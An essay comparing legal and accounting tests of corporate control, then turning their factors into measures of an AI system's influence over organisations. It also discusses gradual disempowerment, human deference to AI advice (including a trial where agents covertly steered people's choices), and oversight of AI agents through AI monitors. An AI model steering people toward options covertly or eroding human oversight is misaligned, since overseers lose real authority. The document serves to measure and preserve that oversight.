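Suppose Orrell sets up an entity called Wray Funding to buy $100 million of equipment loans. A charity pays $1,000 for all of Wray's voting shares and has no other role. Many outside investors buy $94 million of senior notes that pay 5 percent a year. Orrell buys a $6 million junior note, which has no votes and receives whatever is left after everyone else is paid. Under a management contract, Orrell chooses the loans and deals with borrowers who default, for a fee of $500,000 a year.

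The loans earn 7 percent, or $7 million. After Orrell's fee and $4.7 million of interest on the senior notes, $1.8 million remains for the junior note. If Wray closed after one year, the results would depend on default losses as follows.

| Losses on the loans | Orrell's gain or loss on its note | Shortfall for senior investors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gain of $1.8 million | None |
| $2 million | Loss of $0.2 million | None |
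| $4 million | Loss of $2.2 million | None |
| $10 million | Loss of $6 million | $2.2 million |

Orrell absorbs the first $7.8 million of losses: the $1.8 million it would have earned and its original $6 million. It also makes the decisions that determine the size of the losses. It therefore meets both parts of the US test and all three elements of IFRS 10, and must consolidate Wray. Its accounts gain $100 million of loans and $94 million of debt to the senior investors. The accounts omit the junior note because Orrell would otherwise appear to owe money to itself.

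Selling part of the note would probably not avoid consolidation. In another of FASB's examples, a manager must consolidate an entity even though it owns only 35 percent of the layer of equity that bears the first $4 of losses on every $100 of assets. The manager also earns a performance fee.

### Who can dismiss the manager

Now suppose a single insurance company holds all the senior notes and can dismiss Orrell at any time without giving a reason. Orrell still chooses every loan, but IFRS 10 treats such a manager as an agent, which uses power on behalf of others, rather than a principal, which uses power mainly for its own benefit. An agent does not consolidate. The US rules reach a similar result because they may treat the insurer as the one with power.

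The table compares this with other dismissal rights. Everything else about Wray stays the same.

| Who can dismiss Orrell | US rules | IFRS 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Orrell consolidates | Orrell consolidates |
| One insurer, for any reason | Orrell probably does not consolidate | Orrell does not consolidate |
| A majority of 200 investors, for any reason | Orrell consolidates | Orrell probably consolidates |
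| One insurer, only after a breach of contract | Orrell consolidates | Orrell probably consolidates |

The US rules for variable interest entities disregard a right to dismiss the manager unless one party can use it alone. IFRS 10 gives the right less weight the more people have to agree, but an independent board that can act for the investors makes the right more likely to count. The international approach seems better because the US rule ignores how easily investors can act together. Two hundred investors may struggle to organise a vote, but three large funds that speak every week could easily dismiss a manager.

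A right of dismissal must also be usable in practice. The European Commission's text lists barriers such as financial penalties, missing information and a lack of other managers able to do the work. If Orrell alone knows the borrowers and holds their records, the insurer may be unable to use its right.

Moore Global's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* explains that a manager is also more likely to be a principal when its pay is large and variable compared with the returns it manages. If Orrell sells the whole junior note and keeps only an ordinary market fee, it will normally count as an agent under IFRS 10. Under US rules, a fee in line with the work and on customary terms does not count as exposure if the manager has no other significant interest in the entity. Orrell would still make the same decisions about the same loans, but it would no longer include Wray in its accounts.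 Consolidation rules therefore miss some parties with a great deal of power, because they count only power that serves the holder's own financial interest.

### Chinese internet companies

Many Chinese internet groups depend on contracts of this kind to raise money abroad. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in parts of the internet industry, so the company that foreigners invest in, often registered in the Cayman Islands, cannot own the business that holds the Chinese licences. The founders or other Chinese citizens own that business on paper. They sign contracts with a Chinese subsidiary of the Cayman company that typically:

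- give the subsidiary their votes
- pay it most of the business's profits as service fees
- let it buy their shares if the law ever allows this
- pledge the shares to it as security.

The Cayman company then consolidates the business without owning it, because it has both power and exposure. Investors call this arrangement a VIE structure, after the accounting term. Alibaba, which listed in New York in 2014, used one for its licensed businesses.

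Similarly, an American management company that the law bars from owning a doctors' practice may still consolidate the practice in its accounts if a contract gives it control. Among other things, FASB requires the contract to last at least ten years or for the practice's remaining life, and to give the company exclusive authority over almost everything except medical care. The practice must be unable to end the contract except for causes such as fraud or the company's bankruptcy.

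A court might refuse to enforce the Chinese contracts because they get around the ownership limits. The authorities have tolerated them for more than two decades, but that does not guarantee that a court would enforce them against a founder who stopped cooperating. Enforceability matters under both sets of accounting rules. The US rules count only terms with real substance, and IFRS 10's examples of barriers to exercising rights include a legal ban on a foreign investor using them.

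In 2011, Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba had ended its contractual control of the payments business Alipay, which now belonged to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba said Alipay needed Chinese ownership to get a payment licence. Yahoo said it had learned of the change only afterwards. The parties later agreed on compensation, but Alibaba no longer consolidated Alipay. Consolidating a business controlled through contracts is reasonable while the contracts work, because the listed company receives the profits and makes the decisions. But its control depends on the goodwill of the business's legal owners and the state, and the consolidated accounts do not show how much.

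### Should a bank regulator rely on accounting?

Many commenters on the 2019 draft asked the Federal Reserve to drop its presumption that a company controls anything it consolidates under US accounting rules. They argued that the accounting standards for variable interest entities did not match the Federal Reserve's idea of a controlling influence. They also objected that a different body had written those standards for different purposes and could change them at any time. Some wanted exemptions for particular vehicles, such as conduits that issue short-term debt backed by pools of assets.

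The Federal Reserve kept the presumption without those exemptions. A company that consolidates a target because it holds most of the votes already controls it under the 25 percent test. A company that consolidates a variable interest entity must have a substantial ability to direct it, and would often meet another presumption, such as the one for management agreements. Companies could also identify these relationships from accounts they already prepare, which would save work and reduce uncertainty.

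The commenters' concern about changes to the accounting rules was reasonable. Under the 2003 rules, a company could have to consolidate an entity because it bore most of the losses, even if it directed none of the entity's activities. A presumption based on those rules would have been hard to defend. Since 2009, however, consolidation of these entities has required power over their activities, which is close to what the Federal Reserve looks for. FASB might still change its test again and unintentionally alter the reach of bank law.

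The absence of consolidation is much weaker evidence. If Orrell sold its junior note and kept the management contract, it would stop consolidating Wray, and the accounting presumption would no longer apply. The Federal Reserve would still presume control, because its presumption for management agreements does not require exposure to losses.

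## What the tests share and where they give different answers

Two tests can give opposite answers about the same relationship. For example, accounting rules and bank law would disagree if the Orrell Group managed Wray Funding but did not own its junior note. Applying all five tests to one invented relationship shows which facts cause such disagreements.

### One holder and five answers

Suppose Orrell holds 8 percent of the votes in Tarn Instruments. It can send one nonvoting observer to Tarn's board meetings and see Tarn's unpublished technical designs, and Tarn can't adopt an annual budget without Orrell's consent. Purchased inputs make up half of Tarn's annual expenses of $50 million. Orrell supplies 30 percent of those inputs, so its supply contract is worth $7.5 million a year, or 15 percent of Tarn's expenses. Each test needs some further assumption, such as that Tarn is a bank or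 that Orrell is foreign.

If Tarn is a bank, the Federal Reserve presumes that Orrell controls it, for two separate reasons. The first is the veto over the whole budget. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't list such a veto among its examples of limiting contractual rights, but it does list rights to restrict a company's investments or expenditures, which a budget veto does. The second is the supply contract, which exceeds the limit of 10 percent of expenses for a holder of this size. However, 30 percent of inputs amounts to 10 percent of expenses only if inputs are at least a third of all expenses, and they might be less at a real bank, which spends heavily on interest and salaries.

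If Orrell is foreign, it probably also controls Tarn under CFIUS's rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* lists approval of the operating budget among a company's important matters, and a budget veto is not one of the six protections that a minority shareholder can hold without being considered in control. There is some doubt because Orrell can refuse a budget but can't write one. However, in a similar example in the regulations, a 9 percent investor with vetoes over important matters does have control.

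Suppose Tarn is an airline and Orrell is still foreign. Orrell's stake is far below the 25 percent limit on foreign votes, but the Department of Transportation would probably not accept that US citizens had actual control until Orrell gave up the veto. The Department objected to similar consent rights at Virgin America. Its *Order Declining Review* (2004) let stand a judge's finding that the cargo airline ASTAR was independent, partly because ASTAR "formulates its own budget". The supply contract would matter much less, since the Department wrote in the same order that it had never found foreign control merely because an airline got most of its revenue from foreign firms.

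The CMA could well find that Orrell had material influence, though this is less certain. The veto is important because the CMA includes a company's budget in the commercial policy that a holder might influence. Orrell's small stake makes the finding less likely. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA follows through on 4Ps promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance*, the 2025 draft guidance said that a stake below 15 percent would confer material influence only in limited circumstances, with significant other factors. The veto would be one such factor, and the supply contract would be another if Tarn could not easily replace Orrell. It is hard to know how much the observer adds. The law firm Clifford Chance complained that the draft mentioned board observers without explaining how they might give an investor influence.

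Assuming Tarn is an ordinary company with enough equity, Orrell would not consolidate it under US or international accounting rules, because Orrell can block a budget but cannot direct the activities that determine Tarn's results. If Tarn had a 60 percent owner that needed Orrell's consent for every ordinary budget, that owner might not be able to consolidate Tarn either.

### Removing one fact at a time

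The table shows what happens if Orrell gives up the veto, the designs or the supply contract and keeps everything else.

| Test | All the facts | Deciding fact | Without the veto | Without the designs | Without the supply contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Presumption of control | Veto or supply contract | Presumption of control | No change | Presumption of control |
| CFIUS | Probably control | Veto | Covered investment, if Tarn is a TID US business | No change | No change |
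| Airline citizenship | Probably fails | Veto | Probably passes | No change | Probably fails |
| UK merger control | Probably material influence | Veto, supported by the supply contract | Doubtful, unless Orrell is hard to replace | Little change | Less certain |
| Accounting | No consolidation | No power to direct Tarn's activities | No change | No change | No change |

The veto matters most, because giving it up would probably solve Orrell's problem with the airline test and would reduce CFIUS's grounds for review from control to a covered investment. Giving up the veto alone would not satisfy the Federal Reserve, because the supply contract would still be too large. Orrell would have to give up the contract as well to gain the presumption of noncontrol.

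Giving up the designs alone doesn't change the result, because Orrell also has an observer. Under *Covered investment* in the Code of Federal Regulations, observer rights and access to technical information are each enough to let CFIUS review an investment in a TID business. Once the veto is gone, Orrell would have to give up both to avoid review. Removing facts one at a time can therefore make an important fact look irrelevant when another fact has the same effect.

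### Choices in designing a test

All five tests depend mainly on what a holder could do, whether or not it has done it. In the ASTAR case, the rival carriers FedEx and UPS argued that the judge had wrongly looked for a power to "direct or dominate" the airline. The Department of Transportation agreed that the potential for substantial influence was the correct standard, but found that the judge had applied it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the test for a bank's investor is whether it "has the power to exercise" a controlling influence. Past conduct is still useful evidence of what a holder can do, and the CMA relied on it when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

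The tests differ more on four other choices.

| Test | Must the holder own shares? | Thresholds or judgment? | Levels of finding | When does the question arise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Usually at least 5% of a class of votes | Mostly thresholds | One | Throughout the relationship |
| CFIUS | Some equity for a covered investment | Judgment for control, fixed triggers for covered investments | Two | Usually once per deal |
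| Airline citizenship | No | Numerical limits, then judgment | One | As long as the airline has a licence |
| UK merger control | No | Judgment, with percentages as a guide | Three | Once per merger, normally within four months |
| Accounting | No | Judgment, with detailed principles | One for consolidation | For each set of accounts |

To see the effect of requiring shares, suppose Orrell sells its 8 percent stake but keeps its other rights and the contract. The Federal Reserve's tiers would no longer apply. The agency could still presume control under its rule on management agreements, but only if the veto gave Orrell significant influence over Tarn's general management or core decisions. An arrangement with no equity from the start could not be a covered investment. The Department of Transportation would still object to the veto for the same reason.

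UK law can treat a transfer of staff as a merger. When Microsoft hired former employees of the AI company Inflection in 2024, the CMA considered that acquiring the core team and its know-how, along with licences to Inflection's technology, counted as acquiring a business. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb has asked the government to require an acquisition of some minimum size. This would give investors more certainty but could exclude influence that comes entirely from contracts.

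The number of levels in a test affects how much a regulator has to prove. The Federal Reserve decides only whether a company has control, and a company that does takes on all the duties of a bank holding company. CFIUS can review an observer's seat without finding that it gives control. The CMA can investigate again if a holder moves to a higher level, but it then has to decide exactly when that happened, as it did with Microsoft.

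A regulator can wait for some changes to happen if the company has a continuing duty to report them. Virgin America's opponents argued that the Virgin Group's warrants and convertible notes should count as votes. The U.S. Department of Transportation replied that it generally does not count such securities until their owner exercises or converts them. It could wait because the airline had to report any change in ownership, which would lead to another review. The Federal Reserve usually counts options and warrants immediately, which makes sense for investors who stay below its thresholds, since they may have no reason to file anything when they exercise an option.

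Continuing reviews also have drawbacks, because they can reopen a settled arrangement and rivals may use them to cause trouble. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2003 that the department's informal procedure was not always suitable for contentious cases. The department considered changing its procedures for continuing reviews but eventually kept them.

### How purpose changes the answer

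Each test exists to prevent a different harm, which explains most of the results. Bank regulators want to stop commercial companies from using a bank for their own ends, so they worry about a shareholder that is also a large supplier, and they act before that shareholder can dictate anything. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2020) contrasted the control that regulators infer with the "actual control" that accountants ordinarily look for. It expected the Federal Reserve's approach to restrict bank holding companies' investments more, and attributed the difference to concerns about conflicts of interest and the safety of banks.

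CFIUS considers what a foreign investor can learn as well as what it can decide, so access to Tarn's designs matters even if the investor has no influence over Tarn. An airline's citizenship depends on who makes its decisions, so a veto counts for much more than a supply contract. The CMA considers whether Orrell could change how Tarn competes.

Accounting rules serve a different purpose. Each group's accounts should include the assets and debts it controls, and two unrelated groups should not both report all of Tarn's debt as their own. The rules are therefore designed to identify one controller, and a holder that can only veto decisions does not qualify.

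ASTAR is the best evidence that purpose matters, because it was treated in opposite ways under two US laws. US citizens owned all of its stock, but 38 of its 39 aircraft were dedicated to the DHL delivery network, which the German company Deutsche Post owned. DHL had to pay at least $15 million a year whether or not it used ASTAR's flights. The judge found that contractual guarantees protected ASTAR's independence, and the Department of Transportation accepted his finding that ASTAR was under US control.

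In 2003, however, Congress had passed a separate test for airlines that carry passengers or cargo for the Defense Department. An airline failed if it had received at least half of its operating revenue over three years from a foreign person that held a voting interest in it or was owned by a foreign state. The Department of Transportation acknowledged that ASTAR would fail this test. FedEx and UPS wanted the Department to apply the same test to ASTAR's ordinary licence. The Department refused, noting that Congress had amended the general definition of airline citizenship later in 2003 without adding a revenue limit.

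Both answers are reasonable. An airline that chooses its own managers and budget can be independent day to day, but a company owned by a foreign government could still pressure it by withdrawing most of its revenue. The Defense Department has more reason to worry about that during a war. It would be hard to explain why Congress wrote two tests in the same year if it had one fixed idea of control.

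The tests' different purposes don't fully explain their different answers. The airline test was strict partly out of habit. In a statement about its 2006 proposal to relax the test, the Department of Transportation said that officials had allowed "no semblance of foreign control" for more than sixty years, although the words of the statute did not require this. Convenience matters too, since the Federal Reserve largely ignores the target's other shareholders to keep its rule simple.

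### Rules and standards

Regulators also have to decide how much of a test to settle in advance. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the usual starting point on this question, defines a rule as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one that leaves much of its content to be settled afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court must decide what speed was excessive.

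A rule usually costs more to write, but less to follow and enforce. If writing a rule costs an extra *W*, and the rule saves *s* each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall once the number of uses, *n*, is large enough that:

*n* × *s* > *W*

Suppose a detailed control rule costs $2 million more to write than a general standard but saves investors and officials $40,000 per investment. The rule pays for itself after 50 investments, so a regulator that expects three investments a decade should probably write the general standard.

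Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to learn what a rule requires than what a standard requires, because finding out before they act costs less. This favours rules even when a court applying a standard would reach a better decision. A standard can do little to guide an investor who can't afford to predict how a court will apply it.

This analysis fits the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule well. Investors often buy stakes in banks, and the same kinds of rights recur, so the Federal Reserve could turn decades of individual decisions into a schedule. White & Case thought the rule's most dramatic effect was greater clarity and transparency. Disputes over who controls an airline are less frequent and more varied, so a standard is easier to defend there.

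Kaplow separates when a decision is made from how complex it is. A rule can be complicated, as the Federal Reserve's is, and a court can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. People often conclude that rules are crude by comparing a simple rule with a standard that takes everything into account. A 25 percent threshold is crude because it ignores everything except votes, not because it is a rule.

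The UK government's 2026 proposal for a closed list of factors shows the same distinction. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) lists the proposed factors for material influence: a stake of at least 15 percent, or any stake combined with other factors; board rights; vetoes over strategic decisions; access to confidential strategic information; and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* calls the plan much more modest than the bright-line tests used elsewhere. Orrell still wouldn't know whether an 8 percent stake, a budget veto and a supply contract were enough to give material influence.

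Kaplow's argument is difficult to apply to control mainly because investors can change their behaviour to suit the rule. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, made this objection in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A rule-maker might leave out a transaction because it is rare, but once the omission saves people money, they will carry out that transaction much more often. The Federal Reserve partly guards against this by keeping the power to find control on facts outside its schedule, but the more it uses that power, the less certainty the schedule provides.

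### Do holders stay just below the limits?

Virgin America's original share structure is unusually clear evidence that companies sometimes deliberately set their ownership to fit a legal limit. According to figures from the U.S. Department of Transportation, its British shareholders had 283,951 of 1,135,804 votes, exactly the 25 percent the law allowed. To reach that number, the airline gave one Virgin Group executive 100 shares with 1,545.43 votes each and another 100 shares with 193.18 votes each. The British share would have fallen to 24.8 percent after the planned sales of new stock.

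Daniel Bens and Steven Monahan's *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (2008) found that US banks sponsored less short-term debt through conduits after the 2003 consolidation rules, and that some paid to restructure their conduits to avoid consolidating them. This supports the SEC staff's finding that companies changed their arrangements before those rules took effect.

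There is little evidence on tests that combine several kinds of rights, and it consists mainly of individual cases, such as Virgin America and G42's switch to nonvoting shares in Cerebras. Researchers can often count the investors that own 9.9 percent of a listed bank, because large holdings are public. It is much harder to tell whether those investors gave up a veto or reduced a supply contract to avoid a presumption of control, because most of these agreements are private.

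A cluster of holders just below a limit would not prove that the rule had failed. Suppose Orrell keeps its 8 percent of the bank Tarn but exchanges its budget veto for a right to be consulted. It also cuts the supply contract from $7.5 million to $4.9 million, or 9.8 percent of expenses. Orrell now qualifies for the presumption of noncontrol. If Tarn starts adopting budgets that Orrell dislikes, the rule has reduced Orrell's influence as intended. If Tarn's managers still change every budget that Orrell objects to, Orrell's influence has barely changed.

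If Orrell were foreign and Tarn were a TID business, CFIUS could still review the investment after these changes. Orrell would still have its observer and access to the designs, and a right to be consulted about research spending could add a third ground for review.

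## Turning the control factors into measures of an AI system's influence

AI influence is the degree to which an AI system's outputs and actions make, shape or block an organisation's decisions. An AI system owns no shares in the organisation that uses it, but the organisation may still come to act on the system's outputs, much as Tarn's managers might defer to a supplier they can't replace. The factors in the control tests offer a way to measure this influence because vetoes, access to information and dependence can all exist without shares.

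### Why influence can grow unnoticed

A change of corporate control usually leaves a record, such as a share purchase or a new director. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could displace human influence without any such event, and without any AI system seeking power. Firms let AI make decisions about investments, hiring and suppliers because it decides faster or better, and competitors that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the change harder to reverse. Growth can hide the change because the business looks healthy by the usual measures.

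This argument is about whole economies, cultures and states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism matters for the long-run forecast, but a company doesn't need the forecast to check who makes its decisions now. If its measurements barely change over several years of heavy AI use, that would be some evidence against the mechanism.

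*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the nearest existing proposal. It suggests ways to measure how far AI developers have handed research over to their own agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running code. These include recording how autonomously agents do each kind of task, how much computing they can use without approval, and which decisions the company reserves for people. The paper also suggests planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people reject.

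Much of this would work in other organisations, but it does not draw on company-control law. No published work appears to apply tests like the Federal Reserve's or the CMA's to an AI system, so the translation in the table is new and nobody has tried it on a real organisation.

| Factor | What to measure | Where to find the data |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Decisions the system carries out without prior approval | Agent logs and permission settings |
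| Board seats | Its standing roles in bodies that make decisions | Terms of reference and minutes |
| Vetoes | Steps it can block | Workflow settings and override records |
| Information | What it can read, and what people learn only through it | Access permissions and the sources of board papers |
| Management interlocks | Managerial tasks it performs | Job descriptions and staff surveys |
| Business dependence | Work that stops if the system is withdrawn, and the time needed to replace it | Outage records, drills and supplier registers |
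| Removal rights | Who can switch it off, and at what cost | Authority rules, contracts and drills |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the table covers all three. Information corresponds to sensing, votes, board seats and vetoes correspond to decision-making, and managerial work corresponds mostly to intervention. Dependence and removal rights affect whether people could take any of these functions back.

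### Decisions carried out without approval

An AI system's closest equivalent of a vote is a decision it makes that takes effect before anyone approves it. A company can count these decisions and divide by the total number of decisions of the same kind.

Counting decisions without considering their size can mislead. Suppose Tarn's purchasing agent places 940 orders a month on its own, averaging $200, and staff approve another 60 that average $20,000. The agent decides 94 percent of the orders but only about 14 percent of the spending ($188,000 of $1,388,000). Tarn should record both figures, and also how many of the agent's decisions nobody can reverse.

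Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from real use of its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The share with some human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on highly complex ones.

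Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval about 20 percent of the time, and this rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. A measure that counted only prior approvals would exaggerate how much oversight they had given up, so a company should also log interruptions.

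These figures are limited because Claude itself classified the tool calls, almost half of the calls concerned software engineering, and some customers may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Agents have also improved a great deal since early 2026. The study is more useful for showing that researchers can answer the question from logs than for estimating the figures at any particular company.

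Most control tests depend on what a holder could do, but an agent's logs show only what it has done. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the software that runs the agent, without giving the agent any tasks. This kind of inspection could reveal a permission to spend $1 million even if the agent has never spent more than $500.

### What a human approval is worth

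Human approval is a weak check on an AI system if the reviewer accepts whatever the system proposes. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority in 1997. Pistillo and colleagues draw on that work to argue that people who approve decisions tend to accept what their agents recommend. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic trial in which researchers covertly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the human participants chose that option 86 percent of the time.

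Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In another experiment, by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had, which suggests that the effect is not specific to AI.

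Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made their own identification before seeing any advice. In one group, 9.0 percent then switched to a wrong answer the AI recommended, compared with 3.9 percent in the other. Committing to an answer first may have reduced deference, although the task was also very different from reading mammograms.

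An AI system's influence also depends on how easily people can correct its suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A company could therefore change its AI system's influence just by redesigning the approval screen.

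The rate at which people accept an AI's wrong advice can overstate how much the advice influenced them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of help, showing people the AI's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its answers more than half the time, yet their accuracy was no lower than without help, probably because many of them would have been wrong anyway.

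A company therefore needs a comparison group:

errors due to advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

Suppose Tarn plants 20 bad purchase orders among the agent's recommendations, and its reviewers approve 12 of them (60 percent). A similar group sees the same orders without any recommendation and approves 5 (25 percent). The recommendations raise the error rate by 35 percentage points.

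This test has precedents in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds, and that medical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. They add that such tests probably overstate how much people catch, since reviewers behave differently if they suspect a test.

Planted errors measure whether reviewers can resist bad advice, but good advice also influences them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of court judgments against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. They gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones, so the AI's considerable influence improved the reviews overall. To measure an AI's full influence, a company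 would have to compare ordinary decisions made with and without its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

### A seat on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that it had made an AI system called SKAI an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyses the fund's internal documents, including board decisions since 2008. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters. The fund's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI beside the prime minister, who chairs the board, and the fund's chief executive.

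The government's account of SKAI's first meeting, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, describes a modest contribution. SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers in nine months, up 75 percent from 411 billion a year earlier, and forecast that the fund would significantly exceed its plan for the year. The account doesn't mention any vote by SKAI or any decision that its contribution changed. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

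A vote on a board changes the result only when the other members are closely divided, so a better measure than the seat is how often the board's decision would have been different without the system. Minutes could show this if they recorded the directors' views before and after they heard from the system. SKAI might turn out to have more influence through its recommendations on each agenda item than through its vote.

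Less formal roles may matter more. If Tarn's investment committee always starts from an AI system's ranking of projects, the system has a standing role even though no document lists it as a member. An inventory should include every body that routinely receives an AI recommendation before deciding.

### Steps the system can block

An AI system has a veto if a step can't go ahead until the system approves it. Examples include a fraud filter that holds payments and a compliance tool that has to approve every contract. Workflow settings show where these vetoes are. For each one, the company can record how much business passes through it, how often the system blocks something, and how often a person overrules the system.

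As with shareholders' vetoes, some blocks matter much more than others. A filter that stops malicious emails has little effect on a company's strategy, while a tool that can reject any new customer has a large effect.

A low rate of overruling may mean that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking. Tarn could take 50 blocked payments, mix them with 50 that the system allowed, and ask an accountant to judge all 100 without seeing the system's decisions. If the accountant would have paid 20 of the blocked ones but staff overruled the system on only 2, the system's veto is stronger than one would conclude from the override records alone.

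An AI system can veto options without leaving a record. A recruitment tool that shortlists 10 of 300 applicants has in effect rejected the other 290, and the manager who makes the final choice may never see their names. For much the same reason, the Delaware judge in *Basho* counted ties to the people who present a board with its options as evidence of control. To measure this influence later, companies need to keep a record of the options an AI system leaves out.

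### What it reads and what people learn through it

Access permissions show which records a system can read. Access to a company's email, contracts and product designs creates the kind of risk that concerns CFIUS, particularly if the data leaves the company.

What managers learn only through the system matters more for influence over decisions. Tarn could take a month's board papers, list the facts that affected decisions, and check whether any person had read the records behind each one. If nobody had read the records behind 26 of 40 such facts, the board depended on the AI system for 65 percent of those facts. Orrell's finance chief had comparable influence at Tarn through her forecasts.

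*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) examines how AI shapes the premises of decisions that executives then authorise. An executive may think carefully and still reach the wrong decision if the AI's summary leaves out an important fact. To find such omissions, someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the original records, because asking how closely the executive reviewed the summary won't reveal them.

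Safety monitoring at Anthropic is an extreme case. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. The monitors flag one or two records per thousand, so the weekly total is probably between 50 and 100 million records, and the reviewers see at most about one in a million. Other employees see agents' work in their own jobs, so the share seen by any human is higher. But what the safety reviewers know about the agents depends almost entirely on which records the AI monitors select.

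### Managerial work

A management interlock exists when one person has posts at two companies, or when a holder places its own people in a target's management. An AI system can do parts of a manager's job, such as writing forecasts, assigning work, choosing suppliers or assessing staff, without having a post.

The measure is the share of these tasks that the system performs, graded by how much of the work it does alone. Pistillo and colleagues use a six-level scale for AI research that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the middle, the AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction. One level higher, it "leads": it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

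Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, and people still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions about whether to go ahead. An annual survey could have missed most of this six-month increase, so companies that adopt AI quickly should probably repeat the measurement every few months.

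An average can also hide a department that AI runs almost alone. If Tarn's system leads 20 percent of managerial tasks, it might lead a few tasks in every department, or every task in purchasing and none elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that developers report each category of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

The same model may also do managerial work for Tarn and for both its main supplier and its closest competitor. A new version could then change all three companies' decisions in the same week. Tarn's records would not show that the companies share a model, but its software suppliers could tell it which models they use.

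### Dependence, and the EU's existing measure

To measure dependence, a company needs to know how much work stops when the system is unavailable and how long it would take to replace. A system that supports only 5 percent of Tarn's orders but would take a year to replace gives its supplier more leverage than one that supports 80 percent but staff could replace in an hour, at least if the 5 percent are essential.

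European financial regulators already measure something similar. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the criteria. In the initial screening, a supplier must meet three conditions:

- **Reach:** it supports critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the institutions in at least one category, such as banks, and those institutions have 10 percent or more of the category's assets.
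- **Systemic customers:** its customers include a minimum number of systemically important banks and other systemic institutions.
- **Substitutability:** for at least 10 percent of the institutions in a category, either no alternative supplier has the capacity to provide the same service, or moving to one would be "highly difficult".

Suppose a category contains 400 banks with €8 trillion of assets. A supplier supports critical functions at 60 of them (15 percent), which hold €1.6 trillion (20 percent), so it meets the condition on reach. If 48 banks (12 percent) would find it highly difficult to switch to another supplier, it also meets the condition on substitutability. Regulators then assess the supplier in more detail, including how badly losing the service would affect its customers.

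This fills the gap in the Federal Reserve's rule on relationships that are hard to replace. DORA measures dependence across a whole sector, so a company can't simply copy the 10 percent thresholds. But the company can answer for itself the underlying questions about alternatives, migration and the effect of losing the service. Regulators get much of their data from registers in which financial institutions must list their technology contracts, and any organisation could keep a similar register.

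The three European supervisory authorities designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, after giving each a chance to respond (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but no specialist AI developer.

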